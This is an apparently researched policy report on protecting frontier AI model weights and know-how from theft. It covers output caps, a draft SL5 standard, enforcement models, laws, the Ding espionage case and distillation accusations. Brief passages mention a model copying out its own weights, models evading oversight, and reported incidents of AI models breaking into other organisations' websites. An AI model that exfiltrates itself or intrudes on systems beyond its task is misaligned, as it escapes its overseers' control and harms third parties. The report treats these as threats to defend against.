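Without the cap, an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry the same file in 27 minutes. A thief would also have to share the allowance with legitimate traffic. If staff use 9 of the 10 gigabytes, the theft takes 2,000 days unless the thief crowds out normal work, which someone would probably notice. But a thief might settle for a compressed copy that performs slightly worse. A copy a quarter of the size would take 50 days to remove using the whole allowance, so the developer should set the cap according to the smallest copy worth stealing.

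The cap leaves plenty of room for a model that only employees use. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so 10 gigabytes a day is 2.5 billion tokens, enough for 2,500 employees to receive a million each. But a popular product with 100 million customers, each receiving 2,000 tokens a day, would send out 800 gigabytes daily. The developer could run 80 separate groups of machines, each with its own copy of the model and its own cap, but a thief who controlled all of them could take a different eightieth of the weights from each and have the whole file in two and a half days.

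RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. A cap suits an internal model much better than a mass-market one.

Some internal work would also become harder. Researchers who study how a model works internally often record the numbers passing between its layers. With 100 layers and 16,000 numbers per layer, at 2 bytes each, one token produces 3.2 megabytes, so the daily allowance would cover only about 3,000 tokens. The researchers would have to do their analysis inside the isolated area and send out just the results. Training a model across several sites would be harder still. The sites must keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself, and a single exchange of 2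 terabytes would use up 200 days' allowance.

The cap also does not prevent several kinds of theft. Someone with physical access could carry the weights out on a portable drive, or steal a second copy from somewhere without a cap. A small model might fit within one day's allowance. Distillation needs only the model's answers, and a thousand examples of 10,000 tokens each take up 40 megabytes, or 0.4% of one day's allowance. The cap does restrict a model that tries to copy its own weights out as much as it restricts a human thief.

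### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues in the SL5 Task Force published a first set of technical requirements for the highest level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The task force is a non-profit project whose contributors include senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a developer to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It adds instructions for about 40 of those controls, in ten families from access control to supply chains.

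The draft's measures are meant to stop attackers equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the help of a state's existing spy networks. A developer would build a private network with no connection to the internet. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the most sensitive models, and hardware would cap the data leaving them. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and larger transfers between buildings would use encrypted drives. The draft also raises the speculative possibility of training across several sites that exchange drives once a day.

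The first version concentrates on measures that a company can't add quickly, such as those that affect buildings. Any room with access to the protected network would have to meet the rules US intelligence agencies use for handling their most sensitive secrets, with almost no windows, interlocking double doors, and at least two authorised people present at all times. Computers also give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so racks in the enclaves would need 100 decibels of shielding, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Builders can put much of this into a new data centre but would struggle to add it to one already full of running machines.

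Chips take even longer to secure. In an ordinary server, the main processor can read the AI chip's memory, so an attacker who controls the server may be able to read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can lock out the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do part of this, but they rely on the main processor for some protection. Chipmakers' commercial security designs also don't cover physical attacks. The missing features have to be in the design before manufacturing begins, so developers need to ask for them years in advance.

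The third slow task is building a trustworthy workforce. The draft sorts employees into five grades by their access to sensitive models, and those in the highest grade undergo new checks every 13 months. But companies can't search the records that governments use for security clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the most capable states. They suggest companies may need classified contracts or new laws to get government help.

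The draft leaves two further problems open. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. It is also unclear whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from a state, even when two devices from different suppliers encrypt the data in turn. The second problem has become more pressing. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten cryptographic systems, and said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A thief who recorded encrypted weights in transit today might be able to read them in a few years, although the model could be obsolete by then.

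Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research. At that stage a model may be worth more for doing research inside the company than as a product, so the developer loses less by cutting it off from the internet. But according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, unless there is a special effort, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

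### Why know-how is harder to contain

A page explaining a new training method is about 5 kilobytes. It could leave the network in a fraction of a second without exceeding the 10-gigabyte cap, and an employee could memorize it. For this reason, in July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate scale for algorithmic insights. It covers 44 kinds of attack and has five levels of protection, which again correspond to the five classes of attacker.

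A company adds these measures to its protection for weights, and it may choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

The main defence at the higher levels is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. If five teams each know a different essential part of a training recipe, a spy in one team learns only that team's part. However, an engineer in that team may never hear about a problem in another team that they could solve. AI researchers make progress partly by combining ideas, so compartmentalisation can slow their work.

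The first two levels require little beyond good office practice, such as giving people access only to what they need. Level 3 adds formal classification of secrets, separate parts of the network for different projects, and a programme to detect insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers could start on this now. Levels 4 and 5 would require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These burdens are heavier than the equivalent ones for weights, because guarding ideas means restricting whom people talk to rather than just what they do with one file.

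*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 breach at OpenAI in which a hacker reportedly got into the company's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Attackers can learn useful information this way without accessing the weights, because researchers discuss new methods in such systems every day.

### Where the leading developers stand

The most recent evidence is a December 4, 2026 *Financial Times* report on security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has looked into the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected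 that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

That objection to the precise rating is fair, because an outsider can't see how many people have access to the weights or whether the alarms work, and could rate a company too high as well as too low. But Anthropic's own statements also place it well below SL4. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic described its new security measures as protection against non-state attackers. Faisal reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report excluded sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

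The exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters because RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals. A company that can stop an angry employee acting alone, but not a skilled one with lasting access to the machines, seems to meet only part of SL3. Such insiders may also be more numerous than the term suggests, because frontier models run partly in the data centres of cloud companies, whose technicians may be able to reach the machines without working for the developer.

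Other developers' positions are less clear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These frameworks are weak evidence of how well a company protects its models today.

Recent break-ins suggest that attackers can still find easier routes than the ones the highest security levels guard against. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor. They could use the model, which is much less serious than having its weights because the developer can cut off access once it finds out. Later in the year, researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI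 using a rival Anthropic model*.

The Hacktron case also raises a problem for RAND's scale. RAND defines each level by the attackers it can stop, so a company that changes nothing will drop to a lower level as attackers improve. RAND based its lists of measures on what each class of attacker could do in 2024. If AI now lets a small team do what once took a large criminal group, the measures listed for SL3 may no longer provide SL3 protection. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, so the net effect isn't obvious, but the lists need regular revision.

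### Whether any company can resist a determined state

Sceptics argue that no organisation can achieve the protection the upper levels call for. Hackers and leakers have taken secrets from US intelligence agencies, and states have penetrated Iran's nuclear programme and Google, all of which had invested heavily in security. An attacker has to succeed only once, and nobody can recall stolen weights. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, a developer that accepts the restrictions of SL5 will slow its research without protecting its model from such an operation.

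Defenders of strong security reply that it can still make theft more expensive, slower and easier to detect. But a state that has already developed its tools can reuse them cheaply, so RAND warns against judging a company's safety by what it would cost to develop an attack from scratch. Yet using a secret flaw risks exposing it, which would stop the state from using it against other targets. A well-defended company forces the attacker to risk its best tools, and even the most capable states can give top priority to only a few operations at a time.

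Slowing a theft gives the developer more time to detect it. Suppose a developer's monitoring has a 1% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress. If the thief can copy the weights in 27 minutes, the theft will almost certainly go unnoticed. If copying takes 200 days, the developer has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of noticing before it finishes. The developer can then cut the connection while the thief has only part of the model, which is usually of little use. Even if the theft succeeds, the model will be 200 days older, and rivals may have released something similar by then.

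RAND doesn't promise complete protection, so the sceptics' convincing argument against such promises doesn't apply to it. It defines SL5 as security that could plausibly be said to stop *most* top-priority operations. The argument is much weaker against moving from SL3 to SL4, which is meant to stop the more routine state operations that make up most of the threat. It is stronger if a model is so valuable that several powerful states make stealing it a top priority, since SL4 isn't designed to stop such operations. A developer also has few defences against its own government, which can send police to the data centre or order employees to cooperate.

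### The price in research speed

The costs grow steeply at the higher levels, but slower research may be a bigger problem than the money. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming inside the weight enclaves and require every piece of code to be tested and digitally signed before it runs. A researcher who now tries 20 small changes in a day might manage two if each one took half a day to approve. The draft would still allow quick experiments with less sensitive models elsewhere on the protected network. But some of the work that would slow down most, such as examining a powerful model's internal workings, also helps make the model safe.

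A rough calculation shows when a developer would gain from accepting the delay. Suppose it is six months ahead of its rivals and strict security slows its research by 20%, so that it loses 2.4 months of progress over a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of theft that year by more than 40 percentage points (2.4 ÷ 6). If better tools cut the slowdown to 5%, the threshold falls to 10 points. Making security less disruptive could therefore encourage adoption as much as new evidence about the threat would.

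This calculation counts only the developer's commercial lead. If a thief used the model to attack hospitals or design a weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people, so a company that considers only its own interests will tend to buy too little security. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that slows down alone may be overtaken. In its *responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic explains that it always expected strong protection against misuse by states to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and had hoped to coordinate with governments.

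The SL5 Task Force proposes that developers build shielded rooms and order suitable chips now, but wait to adopt the strict working rules, which would slow research, until a model is dangerous enough to justify them. The early preparations cost money but barely affect research. However, the company would have to decide when to adopt the rules just when its research was most valuable and its rivals were closest behind. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do much more about security and that governments should require them to.

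## Ways to make security standards binding

RAND's security levels are only recommendations. To enforce similar standards, a government must decide who writes them, who inspects companies, and what a company loses if it fails to meet them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, describes four ways to make such standards binding. It draws on a comparison of security rules in US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

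### RAND's four models

The last two columns of the table give RAND's own ratings. A red team is a group of friendly hackers who attack a system to test it.

| Model | Who writes the standard | Who inspects | What a firm can lose | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | The institute's staff and government red teams | Money, reputation, permission to train or deploy | High | High |
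| Authorisation for federal use | The office that approves cloud services for federal agencies | An accredited assessor chosen by the developer | Federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and security experts | Outside auditors | Its certificate and reputation | Medium-low | Low to moderate |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Nobody, unless the developer asks | Nothing | Low | Low |

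Government-enforced standards would need an act of Congress. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to adopt a fixed list of security measures, roughly at SL3, and also achieve broader security outcomes at SL3 to SL4, such as keeping skilled state hackers away from the weights. A developer that failed an inspection would get a deadline for repairs, perhaps 30 days for a critical failure. If it missed the deadline, fines could range from $100,000 for gaps in paperwork to $10 million, plus $5 million a day, for wilful negligence. The institute could also stop the developer from training or deploying models.

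Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a company's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with $30 billion in revenue would reach its $600 million cap after 118 days of daily fines. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the cap would be $10 million, so the daily fines would add nothing. A laboratory with no revenue would pay nothing, so the power to stop its training would be the only serious sanction.

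The government could require authorisation for federal use without a new law. The White House budget office would tell agencies to buy AI only from developers approved by an expanded FedRAMP, the programme that already vets cloud services. The required level would depend on the data: up to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement and SL5 for secret intelligence. Today these requirements would limit OpenAI and Anthropic to the least sensitive work at best, since security reviews put both at or just below SL3. The government would have to grant exceptions or stop using their models for its most sensitive tasks. When FedRAMP fell behind with applications in the past, some agencies avoided the rules by using services it had not approved.

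This approach would close one gap. Agencies can already use several frontier models through approved clouds, but that approval does not require all the same controls on the developer's own network, where a thief could find another copy of the weights.

An industry consortium would have committees to set the rules, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. Its members may know of cheap, effective measures that officials would miss. But membership is voluntary, so a strict standard could drive developers away. Electricity companies tried voluntary standards after a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people, but some did not fully follow them. Congress made compliance mandatory in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

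The ratings in the table are informed judgements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which rules had made companies most secure, and they spoke to few people then working at AI companies. Their evidence on inspection is stronger. The US Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked even multifactor login. The department now requires outside assessments for many of them. Health regulators also found widespread failures once they began checking, but at one point they had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. An AI regulator could inspect every frontier developer, because there are few of them.

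### The security clauses now in law

American state laws are much less demanding than RAND's strictest model. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or ...". California's SB 53 contains the same operative words and already applies. The Illinois law also closely mirrors New York's overhauled RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

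These words require the developer to carry out the security measures it describes. They don't require those measures to be adequate, because the developer decides what to promise. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, reads the Illinois law as requiring developers to adopt safeguards against theft from January 2027, but the text doesn't require a framework until a year later and sets no minimum level of protection.

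A developer that promises only to keep out ordinary criminals complies with the law if it does everything in its framework, even if a foreign intelligence service copies its weights. If a rival promises to withstand foreign states but puts only half of the promised measures in place, it has broken the law even if nobody steals anything. The state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both companies to promise little. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

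The phrase "internal or external parties" covers employees as well as outsiders, but a developer could satisfy the clause with a plan that deals only with amateurs. It is also unclear whether a model that copies its own weights is a "party". Another clause may cover that case, since it requires the framework to address models that get around oversight during internal use. The clause on weights does not mention algorithmic insights.

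Even "unreleased" is ambiguous. It probably means weights that the developer has not published, including those of a model it sells access to. But the Illinois General Assembly also used "release date" for the day a model becomes available, so a company might argue that the clause stops protecting a model's weights from that day. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the clause.

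An earlier California bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", including against "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled group, often working for a state, that stays hidden in a network for a long time. Courts would have had to decide what protections were reasonable against such a group, but a developer could not have avoided the duty by promising less.

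European law also comes closer to requiring security. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it will do this. Each signatory defines a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop, which must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat. The signatory must then put in place protections that meet the goal. The Code lists specific measures, such as background checks on people who could reach the weights, but a signatory may substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

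The Code's minimum is therefore similar to the aim of RAND's SL3, which is to stop criminals and insiders. A developer must also prepare for foreign states if it should "expect" them to attack, which seems hard to deny for a frontier model. The Code doesn't specify how skilled an insider the developer must stop. Anthropic, a signatory, has excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its safeguards, and the European Commission may have to decide whether that is acceptable.

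Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore pay €600 million, roughly 200 times the highest Illinois fine for a single violation. But the Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so many closed models may not stay covered for long.

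### What only a government can supply

Even a company willing to pay for strong security needs some information it can't buy. Intelligence agencies may know which states are trying to steal models and how those states operate, which could help companies decide how much to spend on security and on what. However, an industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that officials share too much technical detail, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few of the broad assessments that would help executives make decisions.

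Secrecy makes it harder for officials to share information about threats with AI companies. If they give security clearances to a few employees, those employees can't freely tell their colleagues what they learn. The alternative is a "tearline", a version of a secret report that leaves out anything that could reveal its source. For example, an agency could send every AI company a tearline about a current campaign of fraudulent emails. The companies would search their systems and report back, even if they found nothing. The agency would then give more details to those that had found traces of the attackers.

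Governments can also vet staff using records that companies can't search. A full clearance investigation covers criminal, financial and terrorism databases, and monitoring continues after the person is hired. But only US citizens qualify for clearance, and AI companies depend heavily on foreign-born researchers. Mitch and colleagues suggest a narrower check, such as one for links to foreign intelligence services, with the company then deciding whether to hire the person. The check would need new legal authority, and outdated records could unfairly keep someone from being hired.

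Chemical plants used a simpler scheme that checked names against a terrorist watchlist. It identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to plants. The legal authority for the wider security programme expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it.

Government red teams can imitate foreign states more closely than commercial red teams can, because some use classified intelligence. They also test for longer. Commercial tests typically last two to three months, whereas the US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency. But government red teams are scarce, and CISA lost red-team staff in early 2025. AI companies may also hesitate to let them in, because the testers would see trade secrets and might find flaws that attract a regulator's attention.

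That last worry would be greater under binding rules. In RAND's strictest model, the red team reports to the regulator, so a company might prefer a test that finds few problems. The proposed repair deadline would help, because the company could avoid a fine by fixing what the testers found. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple teaming", in which the testers and the company's own defenders work together openly.

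Governments can also provide secure sites. They already build and approve rooms for handling top-secret material, like the ones the draft SL5 standard calls for. In 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres. The main aim was to build quickly, but sites with existing guards and fences could also make physical theft harder.

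The government can also help by giving guidance. A bipartisan bill would have its standards agency, NIST, advise companies on distillation by foreign rivals (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Fixed lists or required results

A rule can require particular measures or a particular result. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. If the rule required a fence, the university would have to enclose part of an open campus. If it required the university to keep intruders out, the university could put better locks on the building instead.

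Fixed lists of requirements are easier to follow and to check. One security manager said the detailed rules for handling US classified information were easy to comply with because they left so little room for interpretation. But a company may assume it is safe because it has completed the list. Lists also go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them.

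Requiring a result leaves room for new methods, but a regulator can't easily tell whether a company has achieved it. A company with no known thefts may be secure, or it may be lucky or unaware that someone has copied its weights. Red-team tests offer some evidence. If a red team has a 50% chance of breaking in on each test, the company has a 50% chance of passing one test but only a 12.5% chance of passing three, assuming the tests are independent. However, three consecutive eight-month tests would take two years, and the model might be obsolete by then.

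The payment card industry combines the two approaches. Its standard lists detailed measures, but a business may use an alternative if it can show that it meets the same objective. The EU Code does something similar. Combining the approaches seems sensible for AI too, because a regulator can check the basic measures quickly and save its scarce red teams for the developers whose models states most want to steal.

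### How much to publish

Published rules and results let outsiders judge whether a company is protecting its models, but details about its defences could help a thief. The Illinois General Assembly lets developers remove information from what they publish if it would endanger their cybersecurity or reveal trade secrets. They must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. From 2028, the only outsider guaranteed to see the full version is an auditor hired by the developer. State officials are entitled to just a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

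A developer has good reason to hide where its alarms are or which software it uses, but less reason to hide which class of attacker it aims to stop or who has tested its defences. Disclosing the class of attacker and the testers would tell a foreign state little it couldn't learn by probing, but would let customers and legislators compare companies' security.

Mitch and colleagues would also let the regulator name companies that fail to comply. The threat of bad publicity may encourage companies to fix their defences, but a list of poorly defended companies would help thieves. The regulator could avoid this by publishing the details only after the company had fixed the flaw.

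### The burden on smaller firms

Much of the cost of security does not depend on a company's size. A team of specialists that costs $10 million a year takes up 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $50 million one. Small defence contractors, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that security rules make it hard for them to enter the market, and some have given up defence work.

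RAND's example of government-enforced standards could cover very small developers. It would require yearly audits for models trained with 10^23 to 10^26 operations, and at $2 per chip-hour, 10^23 operations cost only about $140,000. Developers of models below 10^23 operations would certify their own compliance but still have to meet the basic list of measures. If that list were set at SL3, as RAND suggests it might be, a university training a small model would need an insider-threat programme. The thresholds are only examples, and a legislature would surely have to raise them.

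The state laws protect small firms by requiring a safety framework only from large frontier developers. But a thief who can't get into a large company may try a smaller one with a comparable model. A better way to protect small firms is to base the required security on how dangerous the model would be if stolen, and to help with the cost. The US government already offers free advice and training to small defence contractors that can't be excused from the rules.

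### The case for established practice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, wants legislators to focus on failures that have already happened. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that familiar precautions could have prevented or limited the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. These include better monitoring and stronger sandboxing, which isolates a program so that it can't affect other systems. They want new laws to close gaps in existing ones, so that AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with other people's security.

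McKinney and Python (2026) report in a later article, *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, that AI systems under test also broke into the Australian healthcare system's website, and that developers didn't discover most of the incidents until long afterwards. If a company doesn't notice its own model attacking someone else's website, it may also miss a careful thief stealing the model. Requiring good sandboxing and monitoring would help against both, and legislators could do so without first settling how dangerous future models will be.

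Established practice is less helpful against foreign states. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five existing security standards and found no detailed equivalent for several important measures, including limits on outgoing data, monitoring of how people and programs use the weights, and the four independent layers of security required at SL4. A law that only made existing standards compulsory would leave these measures optional. New standards can still build on old ones, as the SL5 draft does.

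Congress has not settled on an approach. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would create security standards for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). But at a hearing on December 2, members of a House subcommittee indicated that current law might be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, an earlier report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended making some measures compulsory, depending on the risk, rather than relying entirely on voluntary practices. The recent incidents support that advice, since companies with ample money and expertise failed to take the well-known precautions EFF describes.

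## Criminal law, trade secrets and copying through paid access

Besides requiring developers to secure their models, governments can prosecute the people who steal them. Prosecution usually comes after the secret has been lost, so it mainly helps by deterring later thefts. US law deters employees fairly well but foreign governments poorly. It is unclear how far it covers a customer who pays for a model's answers and trains a rival model on them.

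### What a prosecutor must prove

The offence that fits most cases is theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code. The prosecutor must show that the information was a trade secret, which requires that its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and that it is valuable because others don't know it. The prosecutor must also show that the defendant knowingly took the information without permission, meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. A closed model's weights should qualify easily as a trade secret, although if the developer's security was careless, the defence could argue that its measures weren't reasonable.

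Economic espionage under section 1831 requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The maximum sentence is 15 years per count, compared with 10 for ordinary trade secret theft.

Computer intrusion under section 1030 means intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding one's authorised access. The offence is easier to apply to hackers than to insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to open a file don't break this law by opening it for a bad reason. An engineer who copies documents from a shared company drive therefore probably doesn't break it.

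All three offences require a person with a guilty state of mind. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, perhaps nobody intended the intrusion. Prosecutors would have the same difficulty if a model copied its own weights to an outside server.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. In spring 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. According to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* gives a lower figure, more than 2,000 pages containing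 trade secrets. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. The charges concerned this know-how for building the machines that train models, not any model's weights.

Google took about 19 months to notice that Ding was uploading files. According to the 2024 indictment, in early December 2023 it detected him uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. That November, he had pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing at an event run by the investment firm MiraclePlus, described in The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026). Google learned of the pitch only after he had resigned. It then searched its logs and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Prosecutors also alleged that a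 former intern had swiped Ding's badge for him, according to Bloomberg Government's trial report, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each per category of secret. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts.

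The judge had ruled earlier that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, or the thief to have handed anything over, Courthouse News Service reported. The problem for prosecutors was the timing of their evidence. They based the theft on uploads that ended in April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and later. Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, but the judge said prosecutors had never argued to the jury that this was a theft in itself. He also found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government. He said the later evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

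On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding on the theft counts to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) instead gives the fine as $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing the conviction.

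More than four years passed between the first upload and the sentencing, and the longest avoidable delay was the 19 months before Google noticed the theft. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If such a theft could go unnoticed for that long at Google, a trained thief could probably avoid detection for longer.

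### Who is afraid of prison

An employee in California has a lot to lose, including a well-paid career, savings and the right to live where their family lives. But a sentence as short as Ding's may not deter someone who hopes to found a valuable company. Other thieves have received longer sentences, such as an engineer who got 46 months for taking missile-detection technology from a Southern California company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced*. However, criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. If so, better monitoring inside AI companies would deter more theft than higher maximum penalties would.

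Foreign intelligence officers can work from a country that will not extradite them, for a government that pays them to steal. In 2014 the US charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. But Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, travelled to Belgium, which extradited him, and a US court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. He reportedly went home in a prisoner exchange two years later. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that civil lawsuits also often fail because the thief or the company that benefits is beyond the reach of US courts.

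Prosecution still makes a spy agency's work somewhat harder. Anyone it recruits inside a company usually lives in the US and can go to prison, so fewer people will agree to help, and those who do will want more money. Prosecution does nothing to stop a hacker who needs no inside help.

### Accusations of distillation

A company can distill a competitor's model by training on its outputs, without an insider or a break-in. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September Anthropic raised the number of laboratories to seven. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale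 Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the largest campaign Anthropic described, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges.

| Accused company | Anthropic's accusation | Exchanges alleged | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
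| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million in one campaign | Step-by-step reasoning |

Others have made similar claims. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency issued an advisory on September 8 in which American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

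Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, shared payment methods and technical data that led to particular researchers. It also says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, which came during MiniMax's campaign. This is fairly strong circumstantial evidence if the logs are as Anthropic describes them. But outsiders can't inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the accusations to argue for tighter chip controls.

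The accused have said little in public about the details. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* reported an earlier accusation in June 2026 (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". DeepSeek responded to OpenAI's claim in material published alongside a *Nature* paper in September 2025. It said that it had not deliberately copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that its training data came from the web and so included some text written by AI models. That is plausible, so a resemblance between two models proves little without account records.

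### How much ability the answers carry

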